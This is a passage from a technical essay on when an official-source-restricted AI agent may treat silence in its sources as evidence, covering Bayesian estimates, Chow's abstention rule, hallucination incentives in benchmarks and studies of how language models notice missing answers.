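A single source can also cover one subject well and another poorly. Bayruns García describes Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, who hears that the police pull over Black drivers for no legitimate reason and rejects the claim because he has not read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example the claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him. Bayruns García argues that prejudice makes newspapers less likely to report such facts, and that an unjust social structure makes any reports less likely to reach people who lack the information. An official corpus is probably weakest on the authority's own failures. A department's guidance on a benefit may explain who qualifies without mentioning that the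 department has been underpaying people.

Napolitano's *Echo Chambers* reports Jennifer Lackey's argument that a "good" bubble of trustworthy sources can help people with limited attention form reliable beliefs. Napolitano adds that leaving out some topics does no harm if the sources cover the relevant ones. Alex Worsnip argues against relying on like-minded sources, because even trustworthy reporters tend to omit stories that don't suit their outlook, and people need a range of sources to notice what is missing. Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, disputes the defence of good bubbles. Lackey may well be right about bubbles with adequate coverage, but an agent that does not know its sources' coverage cannot tell whether it is in such a bubble. When the authority has a stake in the answer, Worsnip's worry seems the more serious one.

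Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, defends reasoning from coverage but accepts that people may be unable to tell their good uses of it from their bad ones. The difference depends on whether the experts and the media really are reliable, and Levy thinks people have to live with this. He also limits the inference to matters important enough for news of them to spread. He would not dismiss a video claiming that the range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4, because nobody would report such a small revision. Similarly, silence may give an agent good grounds for denying that a whole licensing scheme exists but poor grounds for denying that a scheme has a minor exception.

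Unlike Levy's layperson, operators can compare the corpus with material from outside the whitelist, including material the agent is not allowed to use. This lets them measure the agent's coverage from outside the closed circle it may be in.

Nguyen distinguishes bubbles, which new information can break, from echo chambers, whose members dismiss new information because they distrust outsiders. An agent should therefore not treat a claim as false just because it comes from an excluded source. If a user mentions a new rule, the agent can ask where they heard of it. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats Goldberg's inference as an extreme case of closing an argument, in which one party dismisses the other's claim after almost no exchange. Asking the user takes little effort and makes that dismissal less abrupt.

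### How much does silence prove?

Probability theory gives the strength of this evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a rule exists. Let $c$ be the probability that the corpus contains the rule if it exists, and $r$ the probability that the search finds it if the corpus contains it. Here $c$ and $r$ correspond closely to a closed world and an extensive search, the conditions that the book chapter *Arguing from Ignorance* sets for a sound argument from silence.

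If the rule exists, the agent finds it with probability $cr$ and finds nothing with probability $1-cr$. If the rule does not exist, assume that the agent always finds nothing. Bayes' theorem divides the probability of silence with a rule by the total probability of silence:

$$P(\text{rule exists} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-cr)}{p(1-cr) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-cr)}{1-pcr}$$

Among 1,000 questions like the user's, a rule might exist for 300, so $p = 0.3$. If the corpus contains 95% of those rules and the search is perfect, the agent finds 285 and misses 15. It also finds nothing on the 700 questions that have no rule. Of the 715 searches that find nothing, 15 are for questions that do have a rule, which is about 2%. The table gives the results for other values.

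| Prior $p$ | Corpus contains it, $c$ | Search finds it, $r$ | Silent searches per 1,000 | Rules missed | Chance that a rule exists despite silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 | 715 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 741 | 41 | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 850 | 150 | 17.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 240 | 40 | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 308 | 108 | 35.1% |

A search that misses 9% of the rules in the corpus more than doubles the chance that a "no" is wrong, from 2.1% to 5.5%. The agent can lower that chance by searching again with different terms, but not below 2.1%, because no search can find a rule that the corpus lacks. If the corpus holds only half the rules, the minimum rises to 17.6%, and the operator would do better to add documents than to improve the search.

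The prior matters just as much. People often ask about a rule because they have already heard of it, perhaps in a letter. If that raises the prior $p$ to 0.8, a perfect search of the same corpus that finds nothing still leaves a 16.7% chance that the rule exists.

Under the formula, silence lowers the probability at least a little whenever $cr$ is above zero, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false in those cases. But if $cr$ is only 0.05, silence lowers the probability from 30% to about 29%, and the slogan is good practical advice.

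An official statement that there is "no evidence" of a risk can follow a thorough investigation or none at all, and the wording may not show which. Cummings (2015) examines such statements in public health, including some about BSE ("mad cow disease"), genetically modified food and breast implants, where they serve as premises in arguments from ignorance, generally to discount a risk. In 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal brain disease in humans, so earlier reassurances based on a lack of evidence were weaker than they sounded. An agent that repeats a "no evidence" statement should therefore report what the authority examined, if the document includes this.

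Several silent pages may also be little stronger evidence than one. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads many copies of the same newspaper and grows more confident with each. If ten official pages summarise one regulation, they will probably all omit whatever the first summary omitted. An agent that multiplied the chances of each omission as if the pages were independent would be far too confident.

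### What the agent must know before it answers "no"

An agent needs to know whether its source determines a fact or only reports it. If a profession's official register determines who is allowed to practise, a person missing from it is not allowed to, provided that the register is current and the agent has the right name. The agent does not need to estimate $c$, because the law makes the register complete.

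For sources that only report, the operator has to estimate $c$ and $r$ separately for each kind of question. It is fairly easy to measure $r$ by asking questions whose answers are in the corpus and counting how often the search finds them. The Open Data Institute's question set would suit this because every question came from a GOV.UK page, but for the same reason it cannot measure $c$. Measuring $c$ requires a sample of rules from sources other than the corpus, perhaps legislation, tribunal decisions or questions that staff have answered. If the corpus contains all of 59 randomly chosen rules, the operator can be 95% confident that $c$ is at least 0.95 for rules of that kind.

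The operator can then work out how good the corpus and search must be. To keep the chance of an undiscovered rule below a limit $t$, where $t$ is smaller than $p$, they need

$$cr \geq \frac{p-t}{p(1-t)}$$

With $p = 0.3$, a 5% limit requires a $cr$ of about 0.88, and a 1% limit requires about 0.98. With $p = 0.8$, a 5% limit requires about 0.99. The right limit depends on how much harm a false "no" would do.

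Some arguments from silence hold up without any assumption about what somebody would have discovered, as *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues. The legal principle that what is not forbidden is allowed may be another example, but an agent would still have to establish that the law contains no prohibition before relying on it.

If the operator has not estimated $c$ for this kind of question, and no completeness statement or register settles the question, the agent should not answer "no". It can say "I found no such rule in the regulator's guidance as of 1 December", which is true whatever the coverage. If the user has a letter that cites the rule, the agent should first ask for the reference and search for it.

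## When should the agent answer, and when should it abstain?

An agent can search thoroughly, find no page that settles a question, and still have a likely answer, either from a page that partly covers the question or from the model's training. Giving that answer helps the user if it is right, but may do far more harm than good if it is wrong. The basic rule for deciding whether to answer comes from selective prediction, the study of systems that can decline to answer, and is older than language models.

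### Chow's rule

Early machines for reading printed text often had to identify characters that had deteriorated in printing. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated each character as a decision under uncertainty. The designer assigns a loss to each outcome in advance, and the best machine is the one with the lowest expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the modern form of the rule and credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is greater than the loss assigned to abstaining.

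To apply this to an agent, give a right answer a score of $+1$, a wrong answer $-L$ and an abstention $-a$. If the agent's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the agent should give it when the expected score beats the score for silence:

$$p - (1-p)L > -a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L-a}{1+L}$$

Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so $L = 9$. If silence does no harm, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure before answering. But silence often does harm, because a person who gets no answer may miss a deadline or give up a benefit they could have claimed. If that harm is twice the good of a right answer, so $a = 2$, the threshold falls to 70%. If silence is as harmful as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the agent should always give its best guess.

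Operators may struggle to set a penalty for abstaining, especially when errors lose money and abstentions take up people's time. They can instead cap the selective risk and have the agent answer as many questions as the cap allows, or fix a minimum answer rate and minimize the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy has the same form whether operators set a penalty, a risk cap or a minimum answer rate. The agent ranks questions by expected loss and answers those below a cut-off.

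If the operator sets the cut-off by testing, the confidence score only has to rank the questions correctly, but the formula above needs a true probability. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time would lose two points per answer on average at $L = 9$. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and propose a separate threshold for each class. An operator could similarly set one threshold for tax questions and another for driving licence questions, since a model may be overconfident about only one of these topics.

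### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose users ask an agent 1,000 questions. The corpus covers 700 of them, and the agent answers 97% of these correctly. It would get 55% of the other 300 right from the model's memory. These figures are invented. If the agent answers everything, it gives 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones. If it answers only the covered questions, it gives 679 right answers and 21 wrong ones.

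If abstaining carries no penalty, answering everything scores $844 - 156L$ and answering only the covered questions scores $679 - 21L$. The agent should therefore answer everything when $L$ is below $165/135$, or about 1.22, and abstain on the 300 uncovered questions when it is higher. Chow's rule gives the same threshold, since $L/(1+L)$ is 0.55 when $L$ is 1.22, and 0.55 is the agent's accuracy on those 300 questions. Wrong advice about tax or medicine probably does more harm than that, so the agent should not answer uncovered questions indiscriminately there.

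At $L = 9$, a guess that is 55% likely to be right matches abstaining only if the loss from abstaining, $a$, reaches 3.5. That could happen if everyone who gets no answer asks an unrestricted chatbot, which is also right 55% of the time, and believes the reply. Their expected score would be $0.55 - 0.45 \times 9 = -3.5$, the same as if the agent had guessed. If only half of them do this and the rest lose nothing, $a$ is 1.75 and the threshold for answering is 72.5%.

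So far the agent has treated all 300 gaps alike, but a confidence score might separate the better guesses from the worse. Say the model is right on 91 of the 100 gaps it is surest about, and on 74 of the other 200. That gives a third policy:

| Policy | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Score at $L=1$ | Score at $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered questions only | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 658 | 490 |
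| Covered questions and the 100 surest guesses | 800 | 30 | 3.8% | 740 | 500 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 156 | 15.6% | 688 | −560 |

The middle policy scores best at both penalties, but a strict whitelist forbids it. Over 1,000 questions, this restriction lowers the score by 10 points at $L = 9$, a small loss in exchange for answers that users can trace to a source, but by 82 points at $L = 1$.

The table also shows why an operator should not compare an agent's average accuracy with the threshold. An agent that answers everything is right 84.4% of the time, well above the 70% that $L = 9$ and $a = 2$ require, but that average includes 300 answers of which only 55% are right. Likewise, GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy score does not show how often its least certain answers are right, and those are the answers a change of threshold would affect.

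### How low can the risk go?

Plotting selective risk against the answer rate turns rows like these into a curve. As the operator lowers the threshold, the agent answers more questions and, if its confidence score helps separate right answers from wrong ones, gets a larger share of them wrong. If the score doesn't help, the curve is flat, because the agent withholds the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines which points on such a plot a system can reach.

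They focused on the case of zero risk, in a setting where some rule classifies everything perfectly and the system has to learn it from examples. The safe strategy is to answer only when every candidate rule that fits the examples gives the same answer. This strategy never errs, and no other strategy that never errs can answer more. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the system comes to answer nearly everything as it sees more examples. If there are infinitely many, it may have to abstain on everything, even when the rules are as simple as straight lines dividing two groups of points.

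A rough equivalent for a restricted agent is to answer only when every reasonable reading of the guidance leads to the same conclusion. This would work well for a fee or a filing date, but it could leave the agent with almost nothing to say about a loosely worded eligibility test. An operator who demands zero errors should therefore expect very few answers to such questions.

### Why models guess

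A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank sets both $L$ and $a$ to zero. The threshold is then zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently after developers have trained them to be helpful and accurate. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher mark. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

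Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in September 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. The argument also applies to agents that use retrieval, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

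OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if abstentions score zero, the newer one scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the reward for a right one. When the penalty equals the reward ($L = 1$), both models score below zero and would have done better to abstain on every question.

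Some evidence from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each output, supports the argument. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani, Puri and colleagues, reports that scoring answers only as right or wrong often makes a model's confidence less accurate and leads it to give more wrong answers in other subjects. The paper's alternative method has the model state its confidence, then subtracts from the score the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that states 0.9 confidence and is wrong loses 0.81.

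Kalai and colleagues would instead change the benchmarks. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if more than $t$ confident, and with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes. This is Chow's rule with free abstentions, so a 90% threshold means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt does not seem to be enough to make a model abstain if its training rewarded guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science and told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and answered wrongly more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that never abstains and is right 90% of the time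 averages about −9 points per question. Models newer than those tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, may do better, but an operator should test whether an instruction to abstain works before relying on it.

The operator's own tests can create the same incentive. If every question has an official answer, as in the Open Data Institute's test, every abstention loses marks. A better test would include questions that the sources are known not to answer, and would score the agent with the operator's values of $L$ and $a$.

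Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to distrust a model's memory where official sources are silent. They show that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. If no official page covers a point, probably few other pages do either, so 55% may be too high for many real gaps.

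### Confidence and answerability

A low confidence score can mean that the model's answer is probably wrong, or that the question has no good answer. Most abstention methods use one score for both cases. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a single score can detect both, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

Wagner sorted questions into three groups: those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly although an answer existed, and those with no definite answer. The confidence score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, separated right answers from the rest fairly well but hardly distinguished wrong answers from unanswerable questions. As a detector of answerable questions, it scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small classifier that used the model's internal state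 as input scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the same task.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the unanswerable questions in this benchmark use different vocabulary from the answerable ones, and a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. Confidence scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 and the internal classifier to between 0.69 and 0.73, so the two signals still differ, but neither is strong. Asking the model directly whether the question was sound reached 0.67 at best.

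Telling one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look out for false assumptions made it challenge more questions without making it better at telling which ones had false assumptions. It challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions, but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the internal classifier rated most doubtful, the model challenged 42% of the questions with false assumptions and 14% of the sound ones. Challenging a sound question is a form of premise denial, so the second result is probably better, even though the model missed more than half of the false assumptions.

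Wagner then built a policy that answers only if both scores clear their own thresholds. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 16 correct answers in the test. Within set limits on both kinds of error, the policy released 12 of them (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a confidence threshold alone. The difference between the signals, which appeared in all five models, is much better established than the size of this gain.

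Wagner calls a question "answerable" when a definite answer exists, which is true of many questions that a restricted agent's approved sources don't cover. If a regulator's fee appears on dozens of unofficial sites but on no approved page, the question is still answerable, and the model's confidence may be justified. A restricted agent therefore needs a separate check that its passages support the answer, however confident the model is.

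In the 1,000-question example, one agent recognised every gap and answered only the covered questions. If it instead misses one gap in five, it also answers 60 of the 300 uncovered questions from memory and gets 27 of them wrong. Its selective risk then rises from 3.0% to 6.3%, or 48 wrong answers out of 760.

### Guarantees, and why gaps break them

Operators want a guarantee that no more than, say, 5% of the agent's answers will be wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) develops a way to do this for neural networks. The user sets a risk level, and the system rejects enough cases to meet that level with high probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a version for language models that works with any confidence score.

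The operator first collects a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers. The agent answers them all, and someone marks each answer right or wrong. For each of several candidate thresholds, the operator counts the errors among the answers that the threshold would release. The true error rate could be higher than the rate observed in this finite sample, so the operator calculates an upper limit for the true rate. The method picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target cannot be met.

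Suppose 700 answers from the calibration set pass a threshold and 21 of them are wrong, a rate of 3%. The operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 4.3%. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by luck, and the method corrects for this. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, an operator needs 59 released answers without an error for a single threshold fixed in advance, or 117 when trying 20 thresholds.

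The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that users' later questions must come from the same mix as those in the calibration set. Questions that the sources don't answer are especially likely to violate this condition, because they come in clusters. When a government announces a new benefit, thousands of people may ask about it before any department has published guidance, and a calibration set from the previous month will contain none of their questions.

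If a new law raises the number of gaps from 300 to 600 in every 1,000 questions, the agent that misses one gap in five will answer 400 covered questions, with 12 errors, and 120 questions in gaps it failed to recognise, with 54 errors. Its selective risk doubles from 6.3% to 12.7%, although the model, the documents and the threshold haven't changed.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show that a confidence filter calibrated on one set of questions can fail on another. They calibrated a filter for the model Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and set it to release only answers with an estimated chance above 65% of being right. On new TriviaQA questions, 23% of the released answers were wrong, within the 35% that the threshold allows. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, 63% were wrong. With a better filter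 that they had trained for the purpose, 46% of the released NQ-Open answers were still wrong.

These figures overstate the errors because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. The filters also had no formal guarantee. Still, both sets consist of short factual questions in English, and a new law could easily change the questions a government agent receives by more than the two sets differ from each other.

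One remedy is to cap the share of unanswerable questions that the system answers, separately from its wrong answers to other questions, as Wagner's policy does. In the example, the agent answers one gap in five both before and after the new law, so it would stay within such a cap even when the gaps double. The cap would fail only if the new gaps were harder to recognise, which is possible when the corpus contains old guidance on a similar benefit. The operator should therefore mark a fresh sample of answers after any major change in the law. Until the operator has done so, the agent should answer questions about the change only when a current passage states the answer directly.

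### Training or a threshold?

Developers can train a model to decide when to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and have a separate component withhold its less certain answers. Comparing the two approaches by accuracy alone can be misleading, because they may answer different shares of the questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right looks more reliable than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most certain answers.

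*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to abstain with setting a threshold on its confidence score. The comparison held answer rates equal and covered three models and three sets of factual questions. The main trained method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. On the questions the TruthRL model declined, the model before training would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. The figure was only 59.5% for a threshold on a simple confidence score, but 84.6% for a threshold on a stronger score based on whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. The trained model still made fewer errors among the answers it gave, mainly because training had also made it better at answering.

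That suggests training a model only for accuracy and adding a confidence threshold afterwards. With a small classifier as the confidence score, this recipe had an average selective risk 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points below those of two other trained methods. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B. The recipe did slightly worse on the other two models, so it and TruthRL seem about equally accurate.

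An operator can change an abstention threshold at any time, but abstention learned through training is harder to adjust. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

Terven and colleagues also got their best results from a separate component, a filter they trained to recognise right answers. Compared with a calibrated filter that used the model's own confidence, it raised the average answer rate on TriviaQA from 20% to 31% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 23% to 14.5%. Their attempts to improve abstention by reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results that varied between training runs. Each of those runs used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

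Mohamadi and colleagues make the strongest case for training. They trained models with a score of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a chosen penalty for an error. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from about 89% to 63%. At every penalty above zero, the trained models did better than a threshold on the confidence that a similar model stated in words. Mohamadi and colleagues did not compare training with the strongest scores in Zhang and colleagues' study, against which its advantage largely disappeared.

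Their approach also needs a separate model for each penalty. When they trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly. On a set of logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

A threshold outside the model therefore seems the better choice for a restricted agent. A wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than one about a library's opening hours, and the operator can set a different threshold for each without retraining the model. However, none of these experiments gave the models documents to answer from, and Zhang and colleagues say retrieval still needs testing.

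### When the agent acts

Some agents also act on what they find by filling in forms, sending messages or making payments. Suppose an agent is preparing a housing benefit claim, and the guidance does not say whether the applicant's lodger counts as part of the household. The agent could stop, or it could finish the draft assuming the lodger does not count and mark that assumption for the applicant to check. Submitting the claim with a signed declaration is harder to undo than drafting it.

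Chow's rule extends to this case if $L$ depends on the step. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a high penalty for medical diagnosis and a low one for homework, and an acting agent needs to vary it within a single task. Let $u$ be the cost of undoing a mistaken step, $H$ the harm if nobody undoes it, and $q$ the chance that somebody notices in time. Then

$$L = qu + (1-q)H$$

For example, if the right step is worth 1, $u$ might be 0.25 and $H$ might be 99. If the applicant is certain to catch the mistake, $L$ is 0.25, and the agent can proceed when it is more than 20% sure the step is right, provided that waiting loses nothing. If the step is irreversible, $L$ is 99 and the agent needs to be 99% sure, so in practice it should wait for the applicant or the authority to settle the point.

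A small chance that nobody notices a mistake raises the threshold sharply, from 20% at $q = 1$ to 84% at $q = 0.95$. A step therefore counts as reversible here only if somebody will actually review it. A draft that the applicant must read before signing qualifies, but a payment they could in principle reclaim may not, because they might never look at it.

The risk of error also grows with each provisional assumption. If a draft relies on three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. The agent should list its assumptions as it works and have someone confirm each one before the first irreversible step, even if they all looked safe when the agent made them.

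Waiting can be irreversible too. If the claim is due tonight, an agent that waits for an official reply may lose the applicant's money, so $a$ is large. With $H = 99$ and $a = 60$, the threshold for submitting is only 39%. The applicant should decide whether to submit, since they sign the declaration and bear the loss either way. The agent therefore has to raise the open question when it first finds the gap, while there is still time to ask the authority.

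## Do language models notice that the answer is missing?

An agent can follow a rule for abstaining only if it notices that the answer is missing. A search that fails to find the answer usually still returns the closest passages in the corpus, which may describe the same benefit in another country or last year's fee. The model then has to recognise that none of them answers the question. Models often fail to do this, although a strict instruction helps a good deal.

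### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if they contain enough information for a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so anyone can apply it with only the question and the passages. An agent could therefore run this check before it replies.

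The researchers labelled 115 hard cases by hand. In many of them, the passages mentioned a name from the question but didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about four of the roughly 50 insufficient cases as sufficient.

Five models then answered the same questions. When the passages were insufficient, the models abstained between 50% and 73% of the time and gave a wrong answer between 15% (GPT-4o) and 40% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the time. There were too few cases to rank the models reliably, but all of them regularly gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

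On larger benchmarks, the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled in a missing step from memory. Joren and colleagues conclude that a system should not abstain every time its passages fall short. That advice is good for a general assistant but weaker for a restricted agent, whose whitelist exists partly to prevent answers completed from memory.

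The models also abstained less overall when they were given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions fell from 100% of questions to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But the passages also answered many of the questions, and the models should stop abstaining on those. Separating the two effects requires testing the models on questions that remain unanswerable after the search.

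### A wiki frozen in time

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built such questions from the history of the video game Minecraft, which gains new items several times a year. They saved all 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and let models search only that copy. A language model wrote 700 questions from the saved pages and 300 from pages that the wiki's editors created later. A second model checked that the saved copy contained answers to the 700 but not the 300, and the researchers reviewed all 300 by hand.

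A model might have learned the newer facts in training, so the researchers asked every model the 300 questions without the wiki. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so it must have guessed those answers from how the game generally works. The other models did no better, so there is no sign that they had learned the new pages.

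One question asks how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The answer is 4, but the item only reached the wiki in July 2025. The saved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own value. Three models replied in three different ways:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It wrote that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists.
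- Llama 3.3 70B, answering without the wiki, invented a value of 8 points. With the wiki it abstained.
- Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points. It then offered the value for golden horse armor.

The last reply is a premise denial, which Thakur and colleagues do not count as a correct abstention. The model had grounds to say that its sources did not mention the item, but not that the item did not exist. A restricted agent that made the same mistake could tell someone that a benefit announced last week does not exist. A person who has seen the announcement may notice the error, but another AI agent that receives the reply probably won't.

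The researchers tested 27 models. Thirteen of these have a thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it replies. The researchers ran those thirteen with the mode on and off, which made 40 configurations in all. Each one answered all 1,000 questions without the wiki, then with five passages from a single search, and then with the option of up to two more rounds of searching. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations. Its first three columns of figures cover the 300 unanswerable questions, and the last covers the 700 answerable ones.

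| | Abstained | Denied the premise | Answered anyway | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to three rounds | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. So passages that lack the answer can help a model abstain correctly, even though abstentions fell in Joren and colleagues' experiments. On average, configurations still gave unsupported replies to 44% of the unanswerable questions.

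Models differed widely. After one search, Qwen3-Next abstained on 13% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, abstained on 88%. Gemini's rate was high partly because it was cautious in general, and it attempted only 79% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B had a better balance, abstaining on 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 96% of the answerable ones. The earlier 1,000-question example assumed that an agent fails to notice a missing answer one time in five, which is close to the best of these models and much better than the average.

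### What an instruction can do

The main DeclineCraft prompt let models use their own knowledge as well as the wiki. Thakur and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt on nine configurations of six open models, which had to answer only from the context and received just the top passage from the search. These configurations declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, which Thakur and colleagues treat as a tradeoff of the instruction.

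Much of that caution is correct for a restricted agent, which may use only the passage it is given. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they were based on, so a restricted agent should have declined up to 54% of them. Some configurations declined too few and others too many. This test is the closest to a restricted agent's real task, and its result is encouraging, but each model had only one passage to read, and a real agent usually has several.

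*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, by giving them five passages at a time that ranked highly in the search but did not contain the answer. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions.

The same instruction often failed when a passage contained a wrong answer. Setiawan took genuine passages and replaced the answer in each with something similar. For example, an article that said Tami Lynn sang a certain song was changed to say Anne Archer sang it. The models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and the highest rate was 74.3%, for one model on one set of questions. In 63% of all their answers, the models repeated the replacement. Asking them to reason about whether the context was sufficient before deciding whether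 to answer lowered the average only to 37.8%.

The altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that answers from it has followed the prompt, which required it to check for an answer but not whether the answer was right.

A whitelist keeps out most planted falsehoods, but it can let in outdated guidance, which has much the same effect. Last year's page about a fee is official, reads fluently and gives a definite figure, so little about it would prompt the model to abstain. An instruction to abstain therefore protects users far better when a page is missing than when it is outdated.

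Setiawan also tried having the models abstain when an answer conflicted with what they remembered. This cut the answers based on misleading passages to 13.3%, but the models' answer rate on good passages fell from 79.3% to 33.4%. The method would suit a restricted agent particularly badly, because when an official page and the model's memory disagree about a fee, the page is usually more recent. Checking for amendments and later editions deals with the problem more directly.

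### Searching again

In DeclineCraft's version of repeated search, the model judges whether its passages are sufficient and writes new queries if they are not. Compared with a single search, this significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised it in none. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Over the benchmark's 1,000 questions, repeated search produced about 6 more right answers and 30 more unsupported replies.

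One question was about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B responded that the context did not contain the answer. After more rounds, it found a page on the Magma Cube, stated that the Magma Cube is "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'", and described its three sizes.

The amount of text seems to be part of the cause. For 11 models, the researchers tried a single search that returned ten passages instead of five. Average correct abstention fell from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten, and to 44.9% with repeated search. So a little under half of the total drop occurred without follow-up queries. The rest could come from the new queries, the extra text they bring in, or the step in which the model assesses its own passages, but the experiment cannot separate these.

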